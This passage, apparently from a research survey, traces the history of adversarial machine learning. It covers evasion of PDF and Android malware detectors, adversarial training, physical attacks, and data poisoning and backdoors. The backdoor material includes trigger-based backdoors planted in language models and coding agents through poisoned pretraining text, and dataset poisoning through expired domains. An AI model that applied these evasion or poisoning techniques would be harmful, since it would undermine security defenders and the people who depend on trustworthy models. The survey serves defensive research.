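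The attacks used 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. An attacker who knew only the features could build a substitute detector from other files and run the gradient attack on it, which cut the median score to 34%. Mimicry, which copies the features of harmless files, cut it to 42%. An attacker who also knew PDFrate's training files and type of model got the median down to 28% with mimicry. Knowing the features mattered most, and knowing the training files and type of model helped only a little. PDFrate had no official cut-off, but a cut-off of 50% would have let through at least three quarters of the files in every test except mimicry by the least informed attacker. Wepawet, an online malware analyser, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

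The same study shows that feature-space tests can overstate or understate a classifier's weakness. PDFrate's designers had simulated an attacker who gives the most important features values typical of harmless files, and had protected the model by adding such examples to its training data. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this attack. It badly damaged accuracy when they changed the feature values directly, but had little effect when they wrote the same changes into real files, partly because they could change only five of the ten most important features. The defence stopped the attack it was designed for, but against Šrndić and Laskov's own mimicry attack, accuracy on the attacked files fell below 10%.

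Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that the inserted text is trivial to detect for anyone who knows where to look. A vendor could delete everything between the index and the trailer.

### Mutating files and running the results

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, NDSS 2016) uses genetic programming to find changes to the files themselves that evade a detector. The method makes random changes to a file, keeps the most promising versions and changes those again. The attacker sees only the detector's score.

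The search gave each object in a PDF a 10% chance of being deleted, replaced or followed by a new object, and it took the new material from three harmless PDFs. It produced 48 variants per round for up to 20 rounds. After every change, a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) opened the variant in an old version of Adobe's PDF reader and recorded the web addresses it tried to contact. If these differed from the original's, the variant got the lowest possible score, and the search replaced it with the original or an earlier success.

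Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs, but only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox. They then dropped those that their software couldn't repack and those that either detector missed, which left 500. They argue that this selection doesn't favour the attack, because real malware authors can build a test suited to their own malware.

The two targets were a copy of PDFrate and the structural path detector that Šrndić and Laskov presented in 2013. Xu and colleagues reported evading both with all 500 files. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for the path detector, mostly in the sandbox. The search also contradicted the assumption that removing content from a malicious PDF would break it. For example, it often deleted the JavaScript keyword, which PDFrate counts but which the PDF reader doesn't need to run a script.

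The successful changes showed what the models had learned. In one case, inserting pages from a harmless document raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and cut PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43. Most of the malware in the training data contained no fonts because its writers hadn't added any text. The font count therefore separates malware from harmless files well only as long as attackers don't add text.

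The reported success rate of the attack on the path detector was too high. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a bug in the attack software that made it test the wrong features. With the bug fixed, the attack succeeded on 84 of 100 test files. The bug might also explain why the path detector caught only 502 of the 1,384 files that reached that stage of selection, although it had missed hardly any malware in its designers' own test. The corrected result still refutes the idea that this detector was nearly immune to evasion.

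### Training on simplified attacks

Inputs for adversarial training are quick to generate if the attacker can change the feature values directly, but the sandbox attack takes minutes per file. In a 2019 USENIX Security paper, Tong and colleagues tested whether a PDF detector trained on the quick kind of attack would resist the slow kind.

Their simplified attacker minimises f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x), where f is the detector's score, x_M and x are the malicious file's feature lists before and after modification, and c is the squared distance between them. When features are yes-or-no, each change adds 1 to c, so with λ = 0.005 a change is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. They added the modified feature lists to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. For comparison, they trained other copies on real files that Xu and colleagues' attack produced from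 40 malicious PDFs. They then ran that attack against every version, using 100 new files. The table shows the percentage of files on which the attack failed.

| Detector | No extra training | Trained on feature changes | Trained on real attack files | Trained on feature changes, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 path detector | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost, its revised version | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
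| PDFrate copy, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% | Not applicable |
| PDFrate copy, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

After training on feature changes, the two path detectors still let through 30% to 38% of the files, compared with 2% to 4% after training on real attacks. Training on feature changes was enough for PDFrate. Replacing PDFrate's counts with yes-or-no values stopped the attack even without extra training, which surprised Tong and colleagues.

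The last column shows a simple repair. Some features, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens, can't change on their own without breaking the malware. Tong and colleagues call these conserved features, and found 8 among the path detector's 6,087. Forbidding the simplified attacker to change them restored most of the missing protection. Ordinary statistical selection didn't reliably find them. When Tong and colleagues reduced a model to its eight most useful features, only three were conserved, since a feature can distinguish malware from harmless files just because malware authors are careless.

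Training on real attacks looked better until the attack changed. Tong and colleagues tried MalGAN, a neural network that learns which harmless features to add to malware. Most of the detectors trained on real attack files missed every MalGAN attack, while those trained on feature changes with conserved features fixed caught them all. The first group had probably learned patterns specific to one search program, while the simplified attacker used to train the second could reach almost any point in feature space. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because nobody turned MalGAN's feature lists into PDFs. But Tong and colleagues got a similar result with a trick that works in real PDFs, rewriting keywords as hexadecimal codes. The numerical PDFrate copy caught 30% of these files after training on real attacks and all of them after training on feature changes.

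So an abstract model of the attacker can produce better defences than a realistic one if it includes a few facts about what malware needs. The study covers only one file type and one training method, and used just 100 test files.

### Four constraints on a real attack

By 2020, researchers had built working attacks on PDFs, Windows programs, Android apps and source code, each with its own rules about what counted as success. Pierazzi and colleagues proposed a common description at the IEEE Symposium that year. In their notation, a function φ turns the real object z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z). The attacker applies a sequence of changes, T, to z, subject to four constraints.

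- *Available transformations*, written 𝒯, are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker might be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the altered object does what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the formal version requires the same results on a chosen set of tests, Υ. The ransomware without its encryption call would fail here, and the web addresses recorded in the sandbox by Xu and colleagues are a test of this kind.
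- *Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, according to a set of checks, Π. Ransomware that called the sound function 400 times might fail. These checks often need human judges.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the changes survive whatever cleaning the defender does before the model runs, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. Λ is the set of cleaning steps. The text that Šrndić and Laskov hid before the trailer would not survive a step that deletes it.

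The attack is then to

minimise f_t(φ(T(z))) over all T in 𝒯,

subject to z and T(z) giving the same result on every test in Υ, T(z) passing every check in Π, and A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A in Λ. The function f_t is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class t that the attacker wants, so the attack succeeds when f_t is below zero. The last condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because a file that cleaning alters slightly may still get past the detector.

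For images, a limit on the size of the change, ε, replaces most of these constraints. In Carlini and Wagner's attacks, as Pierazzi and colleagues describe them, this limit represents both preserved meaning and plausibility, and the fourth constraint doesn't appear.

Meeting the constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. In the ransomware example, opening a print window might require loading a printing library, which adds 0.3 to the detector's score. The total is then 1.6 instead of the planned 1.3, and the detector flags the program again. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features, η. If the attacker wanted to move x by δ, the real file ends up at x + δ + η. Attackers can rarely calculate η in advance for software, so they have to try changes and see what happens.

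They also proved two theorems. The first is that a real attack can exist only if an attack in feature space succeeds within the limits that the real object imposes on its features. The second is that such a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features in a valid object. Digital images come close to meeting this condition, but programs rarely do, so the second theorem is of little use for malware. The first is more useful to defenders, because if no permitted change in feature space can fool a model, no real file can either, as long as the permitted changes include everything a real attacker could produce. A small ε limit can exclude some of those changes for programs, because an attacker can add a lot of harmless code.

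They tested the framework on DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear SVM, and on Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attack takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserts them into malware. It puts each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the piece never runs, but automatic analysis can't easily tell that the condition is false. To keep the result plausible, each piece could add at most one new permission, such as internet access, and it couldn't be one that Android classes as dangerous.

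Every app transplanted without a software error evaded both detectors. This 100% excludes apps on which the transplant tool failed, and Pierazzi and colleagues attribute those failures to bugs in the tool. They also assumed that the attacker knew the model completely. The detectors they attacked examined an app's code without running it, and a detector that monitored the running app would be unaffected by code that never runs.

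Attackers had to change many more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade DREBIN, but the apps that evaded the two had nearly the same size and structure. Most of those that evaded Sec-SVM also stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. A single transplant adds several features at once, so adding features takes much less effort than one would expect from the number changed.

### What became of attacker cost

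Lowd and Meek gave each change to a spam message its own weight. Measures of perturbation size also add up changes, but they weight every feature equally. That is reasonable for pixels, since one is as easy to change as another, but not for malware. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, adding text to the end of a program is much easier than adding a function call. The length of an attack is no better as a measure. One sequence of changes found by Xu and colleagues had 85 steps but affected only 23 of the path detector's features, and many of the other steps did nothing useful.

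Some attacks estimate a model's gradient from its scores alone by slightly raising and lowering one input number at a time and comparing the two results. A full estimate for a 224 by 224 colour photograph would take 301,056 queries, slightly more than the 261,000 messages that Lowd and Meek's attacker typically needed with the full dictionary. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) describes an attack that uses only the detector's yes-or-no decisions, tested on the same 500 PDFs that Xu and colleagues used. The attack counts how many random changes a file can take before the detector accepts it and how many before it stops being malicious, and uses these two numbers to guide the search.

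Query counts are a good measure of how likely a vendor is to notice an attack, and of how hard or expensive the attack is where a service limits or charges for requests. They leave out work the attacker does elsewhere. Šrndić and Laskov ran their search on substitute models and sent PDFrate only the finished files, so their attack needed almost no queries, but they had to rebuild 135 features by hand. They called this time-consuming expert work, though only a small hurdle for a motivated attacker. Xu and colleagues ran each detector on their own computer, where queries took almost no time and the sandbox took up most of the running time.

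Running time is the newer measure closest to an actual expense. Pierazzi and colleagues disguised most apps in less than 100 seconds and never needed more than about 33 minutes, and they concluded that criminals could sell evasion as a service. But time per file leaves out the skill needed to write the tool, and it depends on how many files the attacker wants to disguise. Xu and colleagues saved successful sequences of changes and tried them first on later files. One sequence that inserted a single page worked on 155 of the 500 files, so the effort of finding it was spread over many files, as it is when a spammer reuses a good list of words.

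None of the four studies compares the cost of an attack with what the attacker would earn, although Dalvi and colleagues had done so for spam, valuing each delivered message at 20 units. Spammers lose mainly by making their advertisements less persuasive, and malware may have no equivalent loss. But without some estimate of earnings, we can't tell from 16 minutes of computing per file whether an attack is worthwhile.

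### Printed objects and loan applications

Deep learning researchers also studied attacks that have to work on physical objects. At an ICLR workshop in 2017, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio showed that many altered images still fooled a network after being printed and photographed with a phone. At ICML in 2018, a group including Athalye presented a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled as a rifle from most angles. Security researchers were doing similar work. At CCS in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues presented printed glasses frames that defeated face recognition. They used only colours that a printer could produce and required smooth patterns, so that the frames would look ordinary.

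Two of the researchers behind the PDF study, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, asked the same question about image classifiers in an ICLR 2020 paper with Tong Wu. They found that training against small changes to every pixel gave very limited protection from physical attacks such as the glasses and the stop-sign stickers. Training against an attacker who can place a small rectangle of any pattern on the image worked much better. This is still the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with a different set S of allowed changes. In the other direction, Papernot, whose early attacks on digits had counted how many pixels were changed, guided the Android paper by Pierazzi and colleagues through its final revisions for the IEEE Symposium.

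The same problem has since arisen with tables of data, such as loan applications and records of payments or network traffic. In 2025, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use such data. It credits a paper by Ballet and colleagues with first drawing attention to these models' vulnerability, although the model that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 also used a table of keyword counts.

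According to the review, an altered row has to obey three kinds of rule. Some entries, such as a date of birth, can't change. Others must stay within a range or a list of categories, and some depend on each other. If an applicant owes 900 euros on a mortgage and 100 on a card, the total debt must be 1,000, so an attack that lowers only the total to 950 produces a form that a simple check would reject. A small change can also alter the correct answer. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" affects one entry, but a bank that then refuses the loan hasn't made a mistake.

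The review judges attacks by eight practical considerations. Three of these, feasibility, preserved meaning and plausibility, overlap heavily with the constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set for software. A fourth, efficiency, covers computing time, memory and queries. The review notes that limits on requests and the risk of detection can restrict an attacker, but its definition of efficiency leaves out money and the value of a successful attack. TabularBench, a robustness benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2024, discards altered rows that break the rules of the data.

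## Since 2014: research on poisoned training data

Deep learning researchers wrote little about poisoning in the first years after 2014. The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues excludes poisoning, because its attacker can't change the training data, but the focus on worst-case robustness was not the main reason for the delay. Papers on poisoning were already scarce before Mądry and colleagues published their formula in 2017, and work on poisoning deep networks took off that same year. Excitement about altered images probably contributed to the delay, and so did a computational obstacle. When research on poisoning resumed, most of the attackers it studied also had a different goal from the attacker of 2012.

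### A thin record before 2017

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, list seven earlier papers on poisoning classifiers, only three of which date from 2013 to 2016. The list is not exhaustive, and it omits attacks on other kinds of model, such as those on clustering methods that Biggio and others published at the AISec workshop in 2013 and 2014. But researchers who took up the subject soon afterwards also thought it had received little attention. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, wrote that security research on deep learning had mainly studied adversarial examples. A year later, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, still called studies of poisoned deep networks rare. Researchers introducing a new attack have a reason to call the topic neglected, but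 here the short list of earlier work supports their claim.

The computational obstacle comes from the 2012 method, which calculated how a trained support vector machine would respond to a small movement of the poison point. Doing the same for a neural network requires a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of weights and the time with the cube. For a network with a million weights, the matrix has 10¹² entries and needs about 4 terabytes of memory. An evasion attack on the same network needs one gradient per step. In 2017, Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks resisted poisoning better than other models did, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reported that attacks adapted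 from the older ones did not work on deep networks.

The survey dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, in computer security, and the first general mathematical formulation to 2012. Its timeline dates both backdoors and targeted attacks, which make a model misclassify particular inputs, to 2017. That date is wrong for targeted attacks, at least by the survey's own definition, because the 2008 attack on SpamBayes could already make the spam filter hide one competitor's bid. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the survey, have complained that newcomers date adversarial examples from 2014.

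### From more errors to a hidden trigger

The 2012 attack succeeds if the retrained model makes more mistakes overall, which anyone can see by testing the model on clean examples. A backdoor attack has to leave the results of that test looking normal.

An attacker could plant a backdoor in a spam filter by getting messages containing the made-up word "qorvex" into its training set, labelled as legitimate, until the word has a weight of −6. A spam message containing "refinance" and "winner" that scores 3.5 would then score −2.5 with "qorvex" added, and reach the inbox. Ordinary mail never contains the word, so the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail would hardly change. The limit that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 doesn't protect against this attack, because it concerns how much bad data a learner can tolerate while keeping its overall error low, and the backdoored filter's overall error stays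 low.

Cinà and colleagues treat the different kinds of poisoning as versions of one problem. Slightly simplified, the attacker chooses the poison to

maximise a · L(ordinary inputs, correct labels) − b · L(chosen inputs, attacker's labels),

where L is the loss of the model that results from training on the poisoned data. With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the aim of 2012, to make the model as bad as possible. With a = −1 and b = 1, the attacker wants a model that is good on ordinary inputs and also gives the attacker's labels to the chosen ones. If those inputs carry a trigger, the result is a backdoor. If they are particular unaltered inputs, such as a rival's bid, it is a targeted attack.

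Gu and colleagues studied a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and rejects it if its accuracy on the customer's private images is too low. In one experiment, the attacker added copies of MNIST digits to the training data, each with a few bright pixels in one corner and labelled as the next digit up. The resulting network had an error rate of 0.48% on ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained one, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the bright pixels.

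Gu and colleagues then trained a detector on 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, and it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

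A network with a backdoor kept part of it after a user retrained the network's last layers on clean pictures of Swedish traffic signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

This attacker is much more powerful than a spammer, who can supply only some of the training data. Gu and colleagues justify assuming such an attacker by noting that training deep networks takes so much computation that many users have others do it. Their paper begins its review of earlier research with spam filters and intrusion detectors, unlike the image paper by Szegedy and colleagues, so research on poisoning deep networks stayed connected to the security literature.

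### Worst-case bounds for poisoned data

Some of the new work on poisoning also considered the worst case. In a 2017 NeurIPS paper, Steinhardt and colleagues studied the most damage that any poisoning attack could do to a given defence. In their setup, the defender removes outliers from the training data and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn points to the n clean ones. Here, ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, not the size of a change to an image.

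The attacker moves before the defender trains, so the worst case is a maximum over poisoned data sets of the loss that the best weights achieve. Reversing the order gives an upper limit that is easier to compute. For weights θ, it is

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε · (largest loss on any point that the outlier filter accepts),

and the defender looks for the θ that makes U smallest. If the average clean loss is 0.10, ε is 0.03 and the worst acceptable point has a loss of 5, then U is 0.25. A stricter filter that accepts only points with a loss up to 2 lowers it to 0.16. The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst acceptable point and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. The points it collects also form a real attack, so Steinhardt and colleagues could check how close an attacker gets to the limit.

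They tested two filters that remove points far from the centre of their class. One version of the defender knows the true centres, which no real defender does, and the other estimates them from the poisoned data.

| Data | How the defender finds the centres | Poison added | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 against 7 | Knows them | 30% | At most 4% in the attacks tried; upper limit 7% |
| Photographs, dogs against fish | Knows them | 30% | At most 4% in the attacks tried; upper limit 10% |
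| Film reviews, good against bad | Knows them | 3% | 23%, against 12% without poison |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | Estimates them | 30% | 40% |

The film reviews are easier to attack because text has many irrelevant features, which let an attacker do harm with data that don't look like outliers. The last row shows how much worse a defence can do when it learns what is normal from data the attacker has already changed. With 5% poison or less, the limits for the digits and the photographs stayed low even when the defender estimated the centres.

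The limits are approximate because they assume that the filter removes little useful clean data and that results on training and test data are similar. They also concern average loss, as in 2012, so a model could satisfy them and still contain a backdoor.

### Poison that a careful labeller would accept

In 2012, the attacker chose the poison point's label, which a spammer can't do. Shafahi and colleagues, at NeurIPS in 2018, removed this assumption with clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image looks correctly labelled to a person. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and looks for the image x that minimises

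‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The second term keeps the image looking like the dog, and the first makes the network see something close to the fish. A person labels the result "dog", correctly. When the network learns from it, the boundary between the classes shifts to put that region on the dog side, and the fish goes with it. Nobody alters the photograph of the fish.

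Shafahi and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network and kept the earlier layers fixed. One poisoned image among about 1,800 training images was enough to make the network misclassify the target image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded 57% of the time. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up contributed to the perfect success rate, because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, and so could fit every one of them.

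A single poisoned image failed when training could change all of the network's layers, because the early layers adjusted until the network again grouped the image with others of its class. Fifty poisoned images, each faintly overlaid with the target, succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, though training still started from a pretrained network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended the attack to networks whose details the attacker doesn't know, and *MetaPoison* reported the first success against networks trained from scratch.

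These attacks defeat the best defence from the SpamBayes study. That defence rejected a message if adding it to the training data made the filter less accurate, but a poisoned image that lowers accuracy by 0.2 points doesn't stand out.

### Both groups of conferences, and an award

Research on clean-label attacks and on limits to the damage from poisoned data was published mostly at NeurIPS and ICML. Work on finding and removing backdoors was spread across more conferences, with much of it at security conferences. Detectors of backdoored networks appeared at CCS in 2019, USENIX Security in 2021 and the IEEE Symposium in 2022, while ICLR published a method for erasing backdoors in 2021. Security conferences have continued to publish backdoor research, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), on backdoors in image networks, cites papers from the IEEE Symposium in 2024 and USENIX Security in 2025. These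 examples come from reference lists, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the work each group of conferences published.

In 2022, ICML gave its Test of Time award to Biggio and colleagues for the 2012 paper (ICML, *Test of Time Award*, 2022). The award always goes to a paper from ten years earlier. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the award committee called the paper one of the earliest and most influential on poisoning attacks, which "are now widely studied by the community". Laskov's employer, the University of Liechtenstein, reported that the paper ranked first among the 244 presented at ICML in 2012.

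The committee also credited the paper with starting the thorough study of the problem, and Steinhardt and colleagues name it as the first on poisoning classifiers, although it appeared four years after the SpamBayes attack. In a talk at the conference, Biggio described work from about 2006 to 2010 on simple models in spam filtering and intrusion detection. The three researchers had chosen support vector machines because these were popular and closer to the state of the art, so the paper that machine learning researchers treat as the beginning was already a move towards their interests.

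### The price of a place in the training set

Cinà and colleagues criticise many poisoning papers for unrealistic threat models. Some assume the attacker controls nearly all the training data, and others assume the attacker knows the exact image the model will later receive. Around fifty defences have been tested against small patches added to an image, but only eleven against triggers that are a natural part of the scene.

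*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, examined whether an outsider can get bad data into a large training set. Earlier papers had assumed this was possible. Many collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures anew. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired, so an outsider can buy those domains and replace the pictures. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

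For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (2023), researchers measured how many people such an attack would affect by buying some expired domains, serving no pictures, and logging the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned over six months. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. A second test, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The paper estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the dataset's images, but that might not pay for these attacks, because the 1,000 images needed suitable captions and the domains hosting them cost up to $1,000 in total.

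Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because model developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit that a moderator soon reverts can remain permanently in a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles, without accounting for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried.

They found no sign that anyone had used the expired domains this way. In one data set, only one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. Cinà and colleagues cite surveys in which practitioners rank poisoning as their main worry, and they count real cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users in 2016. But Tay learned directly from strangers, so nobody had to work out how to reach its training data.

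The remedy for the image lists is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so that downloaders can discard any that have changed. Six of the ten data sets in the study adopted it. However, pictures with harmless changes also fail the check. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Three large collections released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings had no fingerprints.

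### Counting documents instead of percentages

Language models train on text from the public web, so poisoning is a worry for them too. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

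"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The study measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the increase exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

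Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, since larger training sets offer more places to plant a fixed number of documents.

The researchers acknowledge most of the gaps in the evidence for that conclusion. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

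Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in a model's initial training text survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the initial text of three models, then used clean data to train each as an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, it survived the clean training, and its success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 92.7% for the largest, with 4 billion. All three models learned from the same amount of text, so the difference comes from model size.

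Those percentages count an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries, and with a different kind of trigger the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. The 0.1% rate amounts to 100 million words or word fragments, over 200 times as many as in 250 of Souly's documents. The lowest rate amounts to about 500,000, close to Souly's amount, and the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time at that rate. Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent.

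Research on poisoning language models has concentrated on backdoors and largely neglected the 2012 aim of making a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) returned to that aim and measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, grows. The simplest theory predicts damage proportional to ε². The loss is flat at the best weights for clean data, so poison that shifts the weights in proportion to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε². Reducing ε by a factor of 100 would then reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000.

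In their experiments, the damage instead followed a non-integer power of ε. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of what a model learns, and a learner that gives weight to rare examples also gives weight to poison. They exactly solved a simplified linear model of this effect. For one distribution of rare examples, cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage only to a tenth if the model has about as many parameters as examples, but to a hundredth if it has far more examples than parameters. They hypothesize that this result extends to real language models.

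## 2018–2025: critics and defenders of the new framing

By 2018, researchers had published so many papers about altered images that some were publicly asking what the work had to do with security. Biggio and Roli, who came from pattern recognition, thought newcomers were ignoring earlier research. David Evans, a professor of computer security, objected to the usual definition of an adversarial example. A group from Google and Princeton that included Goodfellow doubted that most papers on defences were written with any attacker in mind.

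### What the newcomers had missed

Biggio and Roli drew a timeline that connects findings about deep networks with earlier findings about other models. One connection concerns surrogate models, the copies that attackers train and attack when they can't see inside the real model. Biggio and colleagues used them against PDF detectors in 2013. Papernot's group published defensive distillation, which hides a network's gradient, in 2016, and in 2017 showed that attacks built on a surrogate get past it. The 2013 method could have exposed this weakness before the defence came out, which is a better reason to read the older papers than any dispute over who came first.

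Training against the worst change also had a precedent. In 2009, Huan Xu and colleagues proved that a linear SVM can be trained this way without searching for attacks. If each pixel can move by at most ε, the attacker's best move lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. For the four-pixel model with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, the sum is 8, so with ε = 0.1 the score falls by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. Training against the attack therefore amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, so Mądry and colleagues still had to work out how to train those.

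Biggio and Roli cite eleven papers that in effect date the field from 2014, and they class eight as computer security and three as computer vision. Security researchers who took up deep networks therefore share the blame with researchers at deep learning conferences for forgetting the earlier work.

They also objected to judging a system's security by the smallest change that fools it. They illustrated this with iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system recognises 28 objects. Biggio, Roli and others had given the system a safeguard that rejects pictures whose features lie far from those of the training pictures. It helped against small changes, though it caused some extra mistakes on unaltered pictures, and a researcher who tested only small changes would have recommended it. But it failed against larger changes, because the network's internal features for an altered picture became indistinguishable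 from those of the wrong object, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object.

This criticism fits the attacks of 2014 better than those of 2018. The attack Mądry and colleagues used raises the loss as far as it can within a limit, which is roughly what Biggio and Roli recommend.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, compared two definitions. Evans gave the talk as a keynote at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop, which met alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2018. In both definitions, the attacker starts from an input x and wants the model f to give an altered version, x′, the label t. What differs is the other condition:

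- oracle definition: f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x)
- distance definition: f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

B is the behaviour that matters. For a malicious PDF, it might be the web addresses the file contacts when opened. Evans, Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi had tested their evasive PDFs this way. The rest of the file can change completely. Δ is a simple measure of distance, such as the largest change to any pixel. Evans called the distance version the "Biggio" definition, which is a little unfair, because Biggio and Roli want the application to determine the limits on an attacker.

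Evans objected that every model that draws a boundary between classes has adversarial examples under the distance definition, because some inputs always lie close to the boundary. Evans also considered the limit on the attacker's strength very unnatural, and objected that the definition makes all adversarial examples equally valuable.

The objection about boundaries is the weakest of these. Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that nearly every photograph lies close to a boundary, which need not be true of a model with boundaries. Evans made much the same point when warning against the usual two-dimensional drawings, in which only a few samples sit near an edge. With thousands of dimensions, every sample is near the edge of every class.

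To support the objection about value, Evans measured how much the effort needed for an attack varies from picture to picture. One attack used only the network's outputs in response to queries, and the other used its gradient. Both targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

| Attack | Average cost | Average for the 20 cheapest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, queries | 117,820 | 50,240 |
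| CIFAR-10, queries | 60,378 | 15,795 |
| MNIST, gradient steps | 566 | 174 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient steps | 82 | 3.6 |

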